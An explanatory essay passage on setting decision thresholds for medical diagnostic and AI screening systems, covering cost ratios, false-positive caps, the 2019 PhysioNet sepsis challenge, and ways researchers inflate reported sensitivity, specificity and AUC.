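A threshold below the hull is never the best choice. Suppose the manufacturer adds a cut with a false-positive rate of 9% and a sensitivity of 60%. The clinic could already reach 67% sensitivity at that rate by flagging the high group and a random half of the medium group. No clinic would want to flag patients at random, but the comparison shows that at every cost ratio, at least one of the old options has a lower expected cost than the new cut.

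The number of cases found jumps at a corner, but the total cost doesn't. At a cost ratio of 4, flagging nobody has a total cost of 400 and flagging the high group has a total cost of 398. The two choices are nearly equal by the clinic's own weighting, but flagging the high group finds 50 cases and flagging nobody finds none. A small disagreement about the penalty can therefore have a large effect on patients while barely changing the total cost.

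Even when a system gives fine-grained scores, an ROC curve measured on a finite sample is a staircase, with coarse steps if the sample is small. The threshold with the lowest total penalty in that sample always sits at one of the staircase's corners. Some of those corners are there only because of who happened to be in the sample.

### A smooth curve

With the full scores, the clinic's ROC curve has no corners. Solving the break-even rule for the threshold gives

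threshold = 1 + ½ ln(99 / r)

The optimum moves gradually as r changes:

| A missed case counts as | Three groups: cases found | Three groups: false positives | Full scores: threshold | Full scores: cases found | Full scores: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 false positives | 0 | 0 | 2.75 | 23 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 198 | 2.49 | 31 | 63 |
| 40 | 50 | 198 | 1.45 | 71 | 724 |
| 50 | 84 | 1,584 | 1.34 | 74 | 890 |
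| 500 | 84 | 1,584 | 0.19 | 96 | 4,203 |
| 600 | 100 | 9,900 | 0.10 | 97 | 4,559 |

So optimal thresholds in a system like this one do not lie at sharp boundaries unless something other than the penalty creates them. A heavy penalty can still leave the clinic finding very few cases, but the number falls gradually as the penalty increases.

Small errors in the threshold also raise the cost only slightly. With a cost ratio of 20, the best threshold is 1.80. A threshold of 1.60 raises the cost by 3%, and one of 2.00 raises it by 2%. If the clinic gets the cost ratio wrong by a factor of two, using 10 or 40 instead of 20, the cost rises by 6% or 9%, respectively. The cost curve is level at its lowest point, so the extra cost grows roughly with the square of the error. An error of 0.1 in the threshold adds about a quarter as much cost as an error of 0.2.

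However, patients would notice a difference that the total doesn't show. At 1.60 the clinic misses 34 cases and has 542 false positives, while at 2.00 it misses 50 and has 225. The two policies have nearly equal totals only if a missed case should count 20 times as much as a false positive.

For the optimum to move gradually, the curve must also bow outwards along its whole length. A dent in a smooth curve lies below the hull, so the optimum jumps across it.

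### Hard caps

A buyer may skip the cost ratio and require a false-positive rate of no more than, say, 5%. The developer then tries to find as many cases as possible within that cap. Lowering the threshold never reduces the number of cases found, so the best threshold is the lowest one that meets the cap.

| Cap on the false-positive rate | Threshold | Cases found | False positives | False positives per extra case at the cap |
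|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 76 | 990 | 56 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64 | 495 | 27 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37 | 99 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14 | 10 | 1.5 |

The last column gives the cost ratio that would have led to the same threshold. A buyer who asks for a 5% cap acts as if a missed case were as bad as 27 false positives, probably without knowing it. If prevalence were 10%, the same cap would correspond to a cost ratio of only 2.5. The ratio also changes with a better scanner. With the improved scanner from the earlier example, the clinic finds 91 cases under a 5% cap but still has 495 false positives, and near the cap it accepts 64 false positives for each extra case. The whole improvement goes into finding cases, even if the clinic would rather have used part of it to reduce false positives.

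The best false-positive rate is sometimes below the cap. If the clinic also applies a cost ratio of 20, its best rate is 3.6%, so a 5% cap makes no difference. At a cost ratio of 40, its best rate without the cap would be 7.3%, so the cap limits it to 5%. Coarse scores can also keep the clinic below the cap. With three groups and a 5% cap, the clinic can flag only the high group, which gives a false-positive rate of 2%. With a 1% cap it can't flag anyone, though with the full scores it would have found 37 cases under the same cap.

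Statisticians call this approach Neyman-Pearson classification, after the two statisticians who solved the same problem for hypothesis tests. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) recommend capping whichever error is worse, which in their cancer examples is the missed case. For neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, they cap the share of high-risk tumours missed at 10%. The clinic could meet such a cap with a threshold of 0.72, but would then have about 2,340 false positives. A cap on missed cases also puts the optimum at an edge, but one where the system flags many people.

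### Why a threshold exactly on the cap is unsafe

A developer has to estimate the true false-positive rate from a sample, so the obvious method of lowering the threshold until the measured rate reaches the cap can leave the true rate above it. Tong and colleagues tested this method in a simulation with the same two bell curves as the clinic's. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people, about half of them healthy, and in each chose the lowest threshold with a measured false-positive rate of at most 5%. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate under 5%. Measuring the rate by five-fold cross-validation, which averages it over five parts of the data, was no better.

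With 500 healthy people and a 5% cap, the developer may flag up to 25 of them. In some samples, unusually few healthy people have high scores, so the developer lowers the threshold further to reach 25, and that threshold flags more than 5% of healthy people in the population. In other samples the opposite happens. Both cases are about equally common, so the true false-positive rate is above the cap about half the time.

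Tong and colleagues avoid this by leaving a margin and calculating how large it must be. They set aside n healthy cases that played no part in training, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the k-th score as the threshold, flagging only people who score above it. The true false-positive rate exceeds the cap α only if at least k of the n scores fall below the point that a share α of all healthy people exceed. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of breaking the cap is at most

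v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The developer picks the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than the accepted risk δ, often 5%. The rule needs no assumption about the shape of the scores or the quality of the model.

Even the strictest choice, the highest score in the sample, breaks the cap with probability (1 − α)^n. The sample must therefore satisfy

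n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 5% cap kept with 95% confidence, this gives 59 healthy cases. A 10% cap with 95% confidence needs 29, and a 5% cap with 90% confidence needs 45. (The paper prints the last two the wrong way round.)

Fifty-nine healthy cases are enough for the guarantee, but they give a poor threshold. None of the 59 may score above it, and in the clinic such thresholds find on average only about 40 of the 100 diseased cases, compared with 64 at a true false-positive rate of exactly 5%. With 500 healthy cases, the rule allows 16 above the threshold instead of 25, and about 57 diseased cases are found. With 10,000, the measured rate can be about 4.6%. A developer with plenty of healthy cases, which are usually the easier ones to collect, therefore loses far fewer detections to the safety margin.

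The calculation assumes that the healthy cases are independent of one another and come from the same population as future patients. Ten scans of one woman don't count as ten independent cases, and results from one hospital's sample may not hold at another hospital.

### Leaving some patients undecided

Limiting one error rate does not limit the other. If the clinic wants both at or below 10%, no single threshold works, because the lowest rate its scanner can achieve for both at once is 15.9%. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, October 2026) proposes a rule with two thresholds. The rule flags people above the upper threshold, clears people below the lower one and leaves those in between undecided, for instance until they have another test. It calculates the false-positive rate among the healthy people who received a decision and the false-negative rate among the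 sick people who did, and it keeps both below their limits with a chosen level of confidence.

Rava and Gang also simulated two bell curves two standard deviations apart. An ideal rule that knows the curves can keep both error rates at 10% by leaving 19.4% of people undecided. On the clinic's scale, these are the people with scores between about 0.6 and 1.4, or roughly 1,900 of the 10,000. Rava and Gang's method, which had to learn its thresholds from 500 cases of each kind, left 42.2% undecided, more than twice as many. Some of this indecision may be unnecessary, because the method broke an error limit in at most 0.5% of runs at every distance between the curves, although it was allowed to do so in 5%.

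An earlier method in the same comparison sets both measured error rates at their limits. It left fewer people undecided, but it exceeded at least one limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of the runs, depending on the distance between the curves. Setting measured rates exactly at their limits is even riskier with two limits than with one.

Rava and Gang's method can also end up at an edge, where it leaves everybody undecided. This happens when no pair of thresholds passes the checks, and its error rates are then zero by convention. A buyer who wants both limits kept should therefore also ask how many people get an answer. The guarantee holds if prevalence changes, but not if the distribution of scores among sick or healthy people changes. The real-data examples are about reoffending and credit-card debt, so they don't show how well the method works on medical data.

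### Limited follow-up

If the clinic has 500 follow-up appointments and only flagged people can use them, it can find at most 62 cases, by flagging the 500 people with the highest scores. This puts the threshold at 1.70. At a cost ratio of 40, the clinic would flag 795 people if it had enough appointments, so changing the penalty has no effect until the ratio falls below about 24. At a ratio of 20, it would flag only 414 people and leave 86 appointments empty.

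Real hospitals also see patients whom no system has flagged. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can move the optimum away from the edge. In the paper's example, 100 people have probabilities of needing care spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the system ranks them perfectly. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for care if unflagged and a 60% chance if flagged. There are 20 places, assigned at random if more than 20 people ask.

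Flagging the top 20 people produces 20 requests on average, exactly enough to fill the 20 places, and about 14.0 of the people treated need care. Flagging the top 30 produces 25 requests, so five people are turned away, but the number of treated people who need care rises to 14.2. This is because the extra flagged people displace some of those who came unprompted, who need care less on average. Flagging the top 40 brings the number back down to 14.0, because the newly flagged people displace sicker ones.

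Chan and colleagues prove that the best threshold in a large system is either the one that just fills the places or the one that gives the highest average need among the people who ask, whichever is lower. When nobody comes unprompted, the first is always lower, so the hospital should fill its places with the highest-scoring people. A capacity limit therefore puts the optimum at an edge when people can get a place only by being flagged, or when places are plentiful compared with unprompted demand.

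In a simulation based on sepsis data from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, commonly used thresholds gave up to 40% less benefit than the best threshold. A model with an AUC of 0.806 did up to 22.8% better than one with an AUC of 0.826 when each used its best threshold. Both figures depend on assumptions about how staff respond to alerts.

### The 2019 sepsis competition

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Late treatment can kill, but constant alarms also do harm, so a false-positive penalty makes sense here. In 2019 PhysioNet, an archive of medical data for researchers, devoted its annual competition to early warning of sepsis, and the organisers invented a score for it.

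*Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes the task. The organisers published the records of 40,336 intensive-care patients from two American hospital systems, A (Beth Israel Deaconess) and B (Emory). Sepsis developed in 8.8% of the patients at A and 5.7% at B. The records included up to 40 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. For every hour of a patient's stay, an entry had to predict either sepsis or no sepsis, using only the data recorded up to that point. The organisers kept back the records of another 24,819 patients for testing, including some from a third hospital system, C, whose data no team saw.

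The score gave points for each hourly prediction:

| Hour | Flag | No flag | Gain from flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient without sepsis, any hour | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| More than 12 hours before sepsis begins | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 6 hours before | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| When sepsis begins | 0.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The points changed linearly between these times. Each hour of false alarm subtracted 0.05 points, so missing an hour six hours before sepsis began counted as much as 20 hours of false alarm, and missing one three hours after it began counted as much as 40. Reyna and colleagues chose the values to broadly reflect clinical priorities and note that a hospital could use its own.

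The organisers then rescaled the total:

score = (total − total for never flagging) / (best possible total − total for never flagging)

A perfect system scores 1 and the never-flag rule scores 0. As with net benefit, a negative score means the hospital would have done better with no system.

The timing makes this score look quite different from the clinic's simple costs, but Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry, in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, prove that it is a weighted count of errors. For each hour, let γ be the gain from flagging, as in the last column of the table. If γ is positive, flagging is the right decision, and if it is negative, silence is. A wrong decision loses |γ| compared with the right one, so

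total = best possible total − sum of |γ| over all hours decided wrongly

The best possible total score depends only on the data, so maximising the score is the same as minimising the total weight |γ| of the hours classified wrongly. The break-even rule still applies, but the ratio of penalties changes from hour to hour. Hammoud and colleagues used these weights to train their entry, which came sixth.

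In all, 104 teams submitted 853 entries, and the organisers could score 430 of them, from 88 teams. Each team could test up to ten entries on hidden patients from hospital A before the final. Several supposedly separate teams got exactly the same score, and the organisers disqualified five for submitting code that was nearly identical to another team's. The final ranking has 78 places, and these were the top five:

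| Team | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | All hidden patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I get your signature? | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.360 |
| Sepsyd | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.345 |
| Separatrix | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.339 |
| FlyingBubble | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.337 |
| CTL-Team | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.337 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At hospital C, a program that never raised an alarm would have beaten all five. This is not apparent from the winner's overall score of 0.360.

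Most of the failure came from poor transfer between hospitals rather than from the penalty. The teams had tuned their systems on patients from A and B, and the alarms that improved the score there didn't improve it at C. Any system with an adjustable threshold can reach a score of zero by raising it until the alarms stop, so a negative score means that the threshold was too low for that hospital under the competition's scoring rules. We can't tell from the negative score whether a better threshold would have brought it back to 0.4 or only to just above zero.

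The AUCs, which measure how well entries rank patients, suggest that much of the trouble lay in the thresholds. Reyna and colleagues found that entries with a high AUC at A also tended to have a high one at C, with a rank correlation of 0.94, whereas the correlation for the competition score was −0.03. But a rank correlation only compares entries with one another, so it could be high even if all of them had become worse at ranking patients at C.

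One entry shows both effects between the two known hospitals. In *Uncertainty-Aware Model for Reliable Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU*, Pimentel, Mahdi and colleagues trained a model on data from A. It had an AUC of 0.827 and a score of 0.427 in cross-validation. On patients from B, the AUC fell to 0.769 and the score to 0.225. The model ranked patients somewhat less well at B, but its score fell by nearly half.

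A threshold could fail at C for several reasons. Sepsis may have been rarer there, which would make the same threshold too lenient, but the organisers didn't publish how common it was. They say that algorithms did worse if they had learned one hospital's habits of collecting data. For example, a doctor who orders an unusual blood test probably already suspects something, and a model can learn to react to the order, which may mean something else at another hospital.

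The competition is poor evidence that penalizing false positives makes systems stop raising alarms. At 0.05 per hour, the penalty had if anything the opposite effect. When Hammoud and colleagues set their model's threshold for the highest score, it flagged 45.1% of the patients without sepsis at some point in their stay. The penalty was applied by the hour, so many short false alarms lowered the score only slightly, but a ward has to deal with each patient whose alarm goes off.

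The alarms also came too early. The organisers wanted a warning 6 to 12 hours ahead, but at this threshold the median warning came 27 hours before sepsis began. Raising the threshold didn't help, because 283 of the 407 sepsis patients with long enough records scored higher 15 hours before the onset than at it. Hammoud and colleagues blame the weights. An hour at the onset counts 33 times as much as an hour more than 12 hours before it, so the gain from a slightly higher score at the onset can outweigh the penalty for raising many early scores.

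Whether never flagging scores better than using a system also depends on the false-positive penalty. With a smaller penalty, some of the negative scores at C might have been positive, and with a larger one, the scores at A and B would have been lower. Fixing the score for never flagging at zero was useful because it exposed a failure that the AUC can't show.

Training directly on the score did not guarantee success. Hong, Shang and colleagues used the competition's points as the reward for their model in *Early Sepsis Prediction with Deep Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* and reported an average of −0.15 per patient on their validation data. This figure is before rescaling, so it doesn't mean that the model did worse than one that never raises an alarm, which also loses points for every missed hour. They finished 55th, one place behind the organisers' example program.

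Later work has mostly treated the competition as a source of data and models. PhysioNet lists six journal papers that grew out of the entries. Judging by their titles, they cover new features, new models, explanations of predictions or better ways to fill in missing data, and none covers a different penalty for false alarms. Hammoud and colleagues had ended their paper by hoping to explore other scoring functions, because the one they optimised had produced alarms a day too early.

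## How developers can raise the score by choosing the threshold and the cases

In the sepsis competition, the organisers chose the score and kept the test patients' data private, but developers who test their own systems decide where to put the threshold, whom to test and which results to publish. Each of these decisions can raise the measured score without changing the model. Raising the score this way, without making the model better at telling sick people from healthy ones, is an example of metric exploitation.

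Developers can use most of these practices without intending to deceive anyone. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) lists a dozen ways to inflate a model's results and points out that some researchers who use them believe they are following standard practice. Many of the practices are also reasonable in the right circumstances.

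### Reporting the flattering half of a trade

Suppose the developer raises the clinic's threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 and announces that accuracy rose by 13 percentage points and false positives fell by 86%. Both figures are correct, but the developer doesn't mention that the system now misses 34 of the 84 cases it used to find.

Moving the threshold may be right, as it is at a cost ratio of 20, but reporting only one side of the result is a problem because readers can't work out what the clinic gave up.

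*Cyst-X* (2025), a study of AI models that assess pancreatic cysts on MRI scans, shows that a model can have high accuracy and specificity while missing most positive cases. The researchers set each model's threshold on separate validation data, aiming for a specificity of at least 90%. At one outside centre, one model then had an accuracy of 85.6% and a specificity of 92.4%, but a sensitivity of 12.5%. These percentages fit a group of 187 patients with 16 positive cases, of which the model found two. Flagging nobody in such a group would have given an accuracy of 91.4%.

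*Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) reports an even more extreme case. It tested AI models on 809 CT slices, 242 of them with a lesion, using a threshold fixed in advance at 0.5. One of the two processing methods flagged no slices at any of the five settings tested, so it had a specificity of 100% and an accuracy of 70%. Its scores contained some information about which slices had lesions, at least at some settings, but they were all far below the threshold. Fixing a threshold in advance protects against fitting it to the results, but the threshold may still be a poor choice.

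Developers can also choose a threshold that gives high sensitivity but low specificity. Some hospitals are considering AI that would report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* argues that such systems should put sensitivity first, since nobody will look at the X-rays they clear. Studies with thresholds tuned for this purpose report sensitivities above 99%, but specificities of only 28% to 67%. At 28%, radiologists would still have to read nearly three-quarters of the normal X-rays.

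Developers also have a good reason to move a threshold when nobody chose the original one deliberately. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) studies a language model that also reads medical images. When the researchers asked it whether an examination showed no abnormality, its probability for "yes" never reached the default threshold of 0.5, so it always answered no and recognised none of the normal examinations. With a threshold of 0.005, chosen on validation data, it recognised 94.5% of them, and its specificity fell from 100% to 69.6%. For another finding, raising the threshold from the default to 0.899 lowered sensitivity from 99.4% to 74.0% and raised specificity from 10.8% to 81.9%. In both cases, changing only the threshold made the model much more useful.

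These four sources all report both sensitivity and specificity. They are good evidence that AI models can operate with one much higher than the other, but they don't show how often developers publish only the higher figure.

### Choosing the threshold on the test data

A developer has to choose the threshold on some set of patients. Testing the threshold on those same patients can inflate the score.

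Suppose the developer tests the clinic's scanner on 100 people, 10 of whom have the disease, and one of the 10 scores 0.95. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.95 detects that person's disease and raises the measured sensitivity by 10 percentage points. Across all the clinic's patients, the same change raises sensitivity only from 84.1% to 85.3%, because few people with the disease score between 0.95 and 1.0. The developer has fitted the threshold to one person in the sample, so the 10-point gain is unlikely to recur in the next 100 people.

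Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the size of this bias with real patients. The questionnaire, known as the PHQ-9, asks nine questions about symptoms of depression, and a higher total means more symptoms. The researchers pooled the data of 100 earlier studies, with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression according to a diagnostic interview. They treated this pool as the whole population. Youden's index was highest there at a cut-off of 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. (The customary cut-off is 10, and Levis and colleagues don't recommend 8 for practice, because their pool mixes studies with different kinds of interview.)

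They then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people from the pool, each standing for a small study, and did the same for samples of 200, 500 and 1,000. In every sample they picked the cut-off with the highest Youden's index and recorded its sensitivity and specificity in that same sample. For comparison, they also recorded the results at the fixed cut-off of 8. The table gives the average difference from the true values, in percentage points:

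| People in the sample | Sensitivity, cut-off chosen in the sample | Specificity, cut-off chosen in the sample | Sensitivity, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

With a fixed cut-off, the bias practically disappears, so small samples alone don't cause it. The bias affects sensitivity more than specificity because cases are scarce. A sample of 100 contains about 10 people with depression, so each of them changes sensitivity by about 10 percentage points.

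The chosen cut-offs varied widely. In samples of 100 they ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples had a cut-off of 8. In samples of 1,000 they ranged from 5 to 11, and 33% had a cut-off of 8. Every sample came from the same population, so the variation was due to chance. Researchers who find an unusual cut-off tend to conclude instead that their patients are unusual. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires in which the median study had 194 participants and about 20 cases. In 76% of the studies, the best cut-off differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those the researchers recommended their own cut-off for their population.

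The practice is just as common in at least one area of medical imaging. Malignant breast lumps tend to be stiffer than benign ones, and an ultrasound machine can estimate a lump's stiffness relative to the tissue around it, which is called the strain ratio. Mutala, Mwango and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the elastography strain ratio cut off value*, reviewed 65 studies. In 62 of them the researchers took the cut-off from their own ROC curve using Youden's index, in two the method was unclear, and in one they used a value preset by the manufacturer. Sensitivity ranged from 26% to 97%, partly because machines and ways of measuring differed. The reviewers concluded that the right cut-off was still unknown, but they didn't measure how much choosing the cut-off this way had inflated the results.

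The evidence is more mixed for AI. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of 94 studies of AI for an eye disease caused by diabetes, rated 50 of them at high risk of bias in how the researchers ran the AI test and the other 44 as unclear. This was "presumably" because the researchers had optimised thresholds on test data, according to the review. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, by contrast, researchers specified thresholds in advance in 31 of 34 studies. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found only three studies out of 13 in which the researchers hadn't fixed the threshold beforehand, and all three were simulations.

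These ratings also depend on the rater. Mutala and colleagues judged 71% of the strain-ratio papers to be at low risk of bias in the conduct of the test, although nearly all the researchers had chosen their cut-off after seeing the results. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* gives the same low-risk rating to 27 of 29 studies, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that the researchers chose their thresholds before seeing the results.

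*CARE-X* (2026) describes an AI model that reads X-rays. Its developers had chosen a threshold for each condition on the same 1,047 images they used to evaluate the model. To see how much this had raised the scores, they split the images into three parts, chose the thresholds on two parts and measured performance on the third, and repeated this for each part. For these conditions, reusing the images had made little difference. No sensitivity or specificity changed by more than 3.8 percentage points, and sensitivity for fractures went from 62.0% to 62.2%.

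However, they left out wrongly placed tubes and lines, the condition where harm was most likely. Only 38 images showed one, which they considered too few to choose a stable threshold on part of the data. With so few cases, the original threshold for this condition is also the most open to the bias that Levis and colleagues measured.

Researchers sometimes have to choose a threshold on the test data. The first to study a new diagnostic test have no established cut-off to use and may have too few patients to set some aside for choosing one. They can still propose a cut-off, provided readers treat its sensitivity and specificity as optimistic until someone measures them again on new patients.

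Researchers can also choose the rule that defines the best threshold. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (Ghosal, 2025) describes four. Researchers can maximise Youden's index, maximise the product of sensitivity and specificity, pick the point of the ROC curve closest to the top left corner, or look for a point where both sensitivity and specificity are close to the AUC. In the clinic, all four rules give a threshold of 1.00 because the two bell curves are equally wide. If the scores of diseased patients were spread twice as widely around the same mean, Youden's index would give a threshold of 1.24, with 65 cases found and about 1,070 false positives. The closest-corner rule would give 0.89, with 71 cases found and about 1,850 false positives. A developer can defend choosing either rule beforehand, but trying them all and keeping the one with the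 best results is another way of fitting the threshold to the test data.

### Reporting only the thresholds that did well

Researchers who test a dozen thresholds often publish the results for only one or two. This causes problems when somebody combines the studies, though it may seem harmless in a single study because journals have limited space and a doctor can use only one cut-off at a time.

Suppose two hospitals each test the clinic's scanner on a few patients. At one, the cases happen to have low scores, and a threshold of 0.5 works best, with a sensitivity of 80%. At the other, the cases happen to have high scores, and a threshold of 1.5 works best, with a sensitivity of 90%. Each hospital publishes only the result at its best threshold. Readers of both papers will see sensitivity rise from 80% to 90% as the threshold becomes stricter, when the true sensitivity falls from 93% to 69%.

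Something similar happened with the PHQ-9. *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2)* (Thombs, Benedetti and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2012 meta-analysis in which sensitivity improved as the cut-off increased. This is impossible in a single set of patients, because anyone who reaches a higher cut-off also reaches every lower one. The meta-analysts could use only the cut-offs that each study had published, so the estimate for each cut-off came from a different selection of studies. According to Levis and colleagues, later research found a regular pattern in which selective reporting makes sensitivity look too low below the standard cut-off and too high above it.

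A newer review, *Validity of the Spanish-Language Patient Health Questionnaires 2 and 9*, shows a similar oddity. It covers nine studies of the PHQ-9, eight of which used ROC analysis to choose their cut-offs, which ranged from 5 to 12. Pooled specificity was 82% in the six studies with a cut-off below 10 and 75% in the three with a cut-off of 10 or more, although a higher cut-off should give more healthy people a negative result. Sensitivity was almost the same in the two groups, at 87% and 86%. With so few studies, the difference in specificity could be due to chance, or the patients may have differed between the groups.

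This evidence comes from questionnaires, but the same problem arises when AI developers report sensitivity and specificity only at a threshold they picked after seeing the results. A continuous score also gives them many more thresholds to pick from than a questionnaire does.

### Enriching the test set

The clinic would have to examine 10,000 people to include 100 with the disease, and every one of them would need a biopsy or years of follow-up to establish the truth. A developer can get the same 100 cases much more cheaply by recruiting 100 patients with a known diagnosis and 100 healthy people. Sensitivity and specificity should come out the same, apart from chance, if both groups resemble the people the clinic would see. The positive predictive value won't. At threshold 2.0, scaled to 10,000 people tested:

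| Prevalence in the test set | Cases found | Cases missed | False positives | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 50 | 225 | 18% | 97% |
| 10% | 500 | 500 | 205 | 71% | 93% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 114 | 96% | 74% |

A brochure could truthfully state that 96% of the people flagged in the developer's study had the disease, even though four out of five people flagged at the clinic would be healthy. Raising the share of cases to half of the test set lowers accuracy, because this threshold misses half of all cases. Anyone who knows the clinic's prevalence can correct the 96% figure by recalculating the positive predictive value from sensitivity and specificity.

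No such correction is available when the developer changes the kind of sick people in the set. If the clinic's developer recruits patients with advanced disease, whose scores average 3 instead of 2, the system finds 84% of cases at threshold 2.0, and its AUC is 0.98. The better scanner in the earlier example produced the same figures, but here the scanner is unchanged. Recruiting unusually fit volunteers as the healthy group similarly raises specificity.

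Deliberate enrichment can also make a test more demanding or more informative. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports on software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor. The study plan called for at least 200 eyes with disease and 140 without, so well over half would be diseased. At least 20 had to have severe disease, because with too few severe cases it would have been hard to judge how the system handles them. Readers can allow for these numbers because the plan states them.

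Reviewers have documented selective recruitment in AI studies. In the lupus review, 18 of 29 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection, mainly because the researchers hadn't recruited consecutive patients, had compared known cases with a separate control group, or had excluded people inappropriately. The review of diabetic eye disease rated 63 of its 94 studies at high risk, mostly because they used public datasets retrospectively. In the breast-screening review, two of the 13 studies had left out a sizeable share of routine screens.

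Some studies of regulated products use such designs too. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1995 and 2023. Of the 368 devices with a reported study type, 63 relied on a case-control study, in which researchers recruit sick and healthy people separately. The design is legitimate, and the count isn't evidence that any manufacturer misquoted a predictive value.

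### Leaving out undecided and difficult cases

Many systems give no answer when an image is blurred or a score falls close to the threshold. This can be good medical practice, because the patient can have another scan or see a specialist. The reported performance then depends on which patients the developer counts.

Suppose the clinic uses the two thresholds described earlier and leaves everyone who scores between 0.6 and 1.4 undecided:

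| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 800 |
| Undecided | 19 | 1,916 |
| Cleared | 8 | 7,185 |

Leaving out the undecided people gives a sensitivity of 73 out of 81, or 90%, and a specificity of 90%. With a single threshold of 1.0 and nobody left out, both are 84%. The developer gains six percentage points on each measure by excluding the fifth of patients on whom the scanner does worst.

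If the clinic instead counts every undecided person as an error, sensitivity and specificity both drop to 73%. That is a strict count, since undecided people do get another test. With that follow-up, the clinic would have to examine 2,716 healthy people (800 flagged and 1,916 undecided), compared with 1,571 under the single threshold, but it could find up to 92 cases instead of 84. That may well be worthwhile, but the clinic can't judge it from "90% sensitivity and 90% specificity".

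The study of diabetic eye disease planned to report both missing figures. The first, which it calls diagnosability, is how often the system produced a result. The second is sensitivity and specificity with the worst possible values filled in for missing results. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) takes a similarly open approach. Its system sets aside the images with the most uncertain predictions, and the researchers chose in advance what share to keep, from 50% to 95%. They set the uncertainty limit on data they did not use for training or the final test. When no threshold reached the required predictive value, the system did not make the recommendation that depended on it.

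Other researchers are less careful. In the review of radiotherapy and heart damage, only 62% of the 34 AI studies included all patients in the final analysis. The reviewers don't say how much the omissions changed the results. Some patients drop out for reasons unrelated to how difficult their scans are, and leaving them out doesn't necessarily raise the model's score.

### Tuning to a pass mark

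A regulator, buyer or professional body may require a minimum sensitivity and specificity. Developers will set the threshold to meet these minimums, which is acceptable if they do so before the final test.

*Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) describes a model that helps a public defibrillator determine, during chest compressions, whether the patient's heart rhythm calls for a shock. The American Heart Association sets different minimums for sensitivity and specificity, and the specificity minimum is harder to reach. The researchers therefore considered only thresholds that met the sensitivity minimum and chose the one with the highest specificity. The chosen threshold was 0.70 instead of the default 0.50. They selected it on validation data, using a procedure they had settled before seeing any test results, and applied it unchanged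 to the test patients.

Even here, the researchers had to refine the procedure twice before it gave meaningful results. One refinement was to calculate specificity only over heart rhythm types that occurred in both datasets. This was sensible, but it shows how many choices can lie behind one prespecified threshold.

The clinic's scanner would meet a requirement of 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity at any threshold between 0.84 and 1.16. At 0.84 it finds 88 cases with 1,980 false positives, and at 1.16 it finds 80 cases with about 1,220. The developer can choose a threshold to suit the clinic's cost ratio or to make the scanner look better in an advertisement.

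A requirement of 85% for both measures is harder to meet, because the scanner can reach at most 84.1% for both at once. But a test on 100 sick and 100 healthy people is so imprecise that the scanner would still have roughly a one-in-five chance of passing at threshold 1.0. A developer who tested it on three such groups and submitted the best result would pass about half the time. Adjusting the threshold after each test would improve the odds further, and the developer could do all of this without falsifying any numbers.

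White and colleagues looked for signs of this behaviour in medical research by using a program to collect 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of published papers. They grouped the values into bins 0.01 wide. Many researchers call AUC values above 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 "acceptable", "good" or "excellent", although there is no official pass mark. If researchers had simply reported what they found, the counts should have followed a smooth curve. Instead, there were thousands more values than expected just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below.

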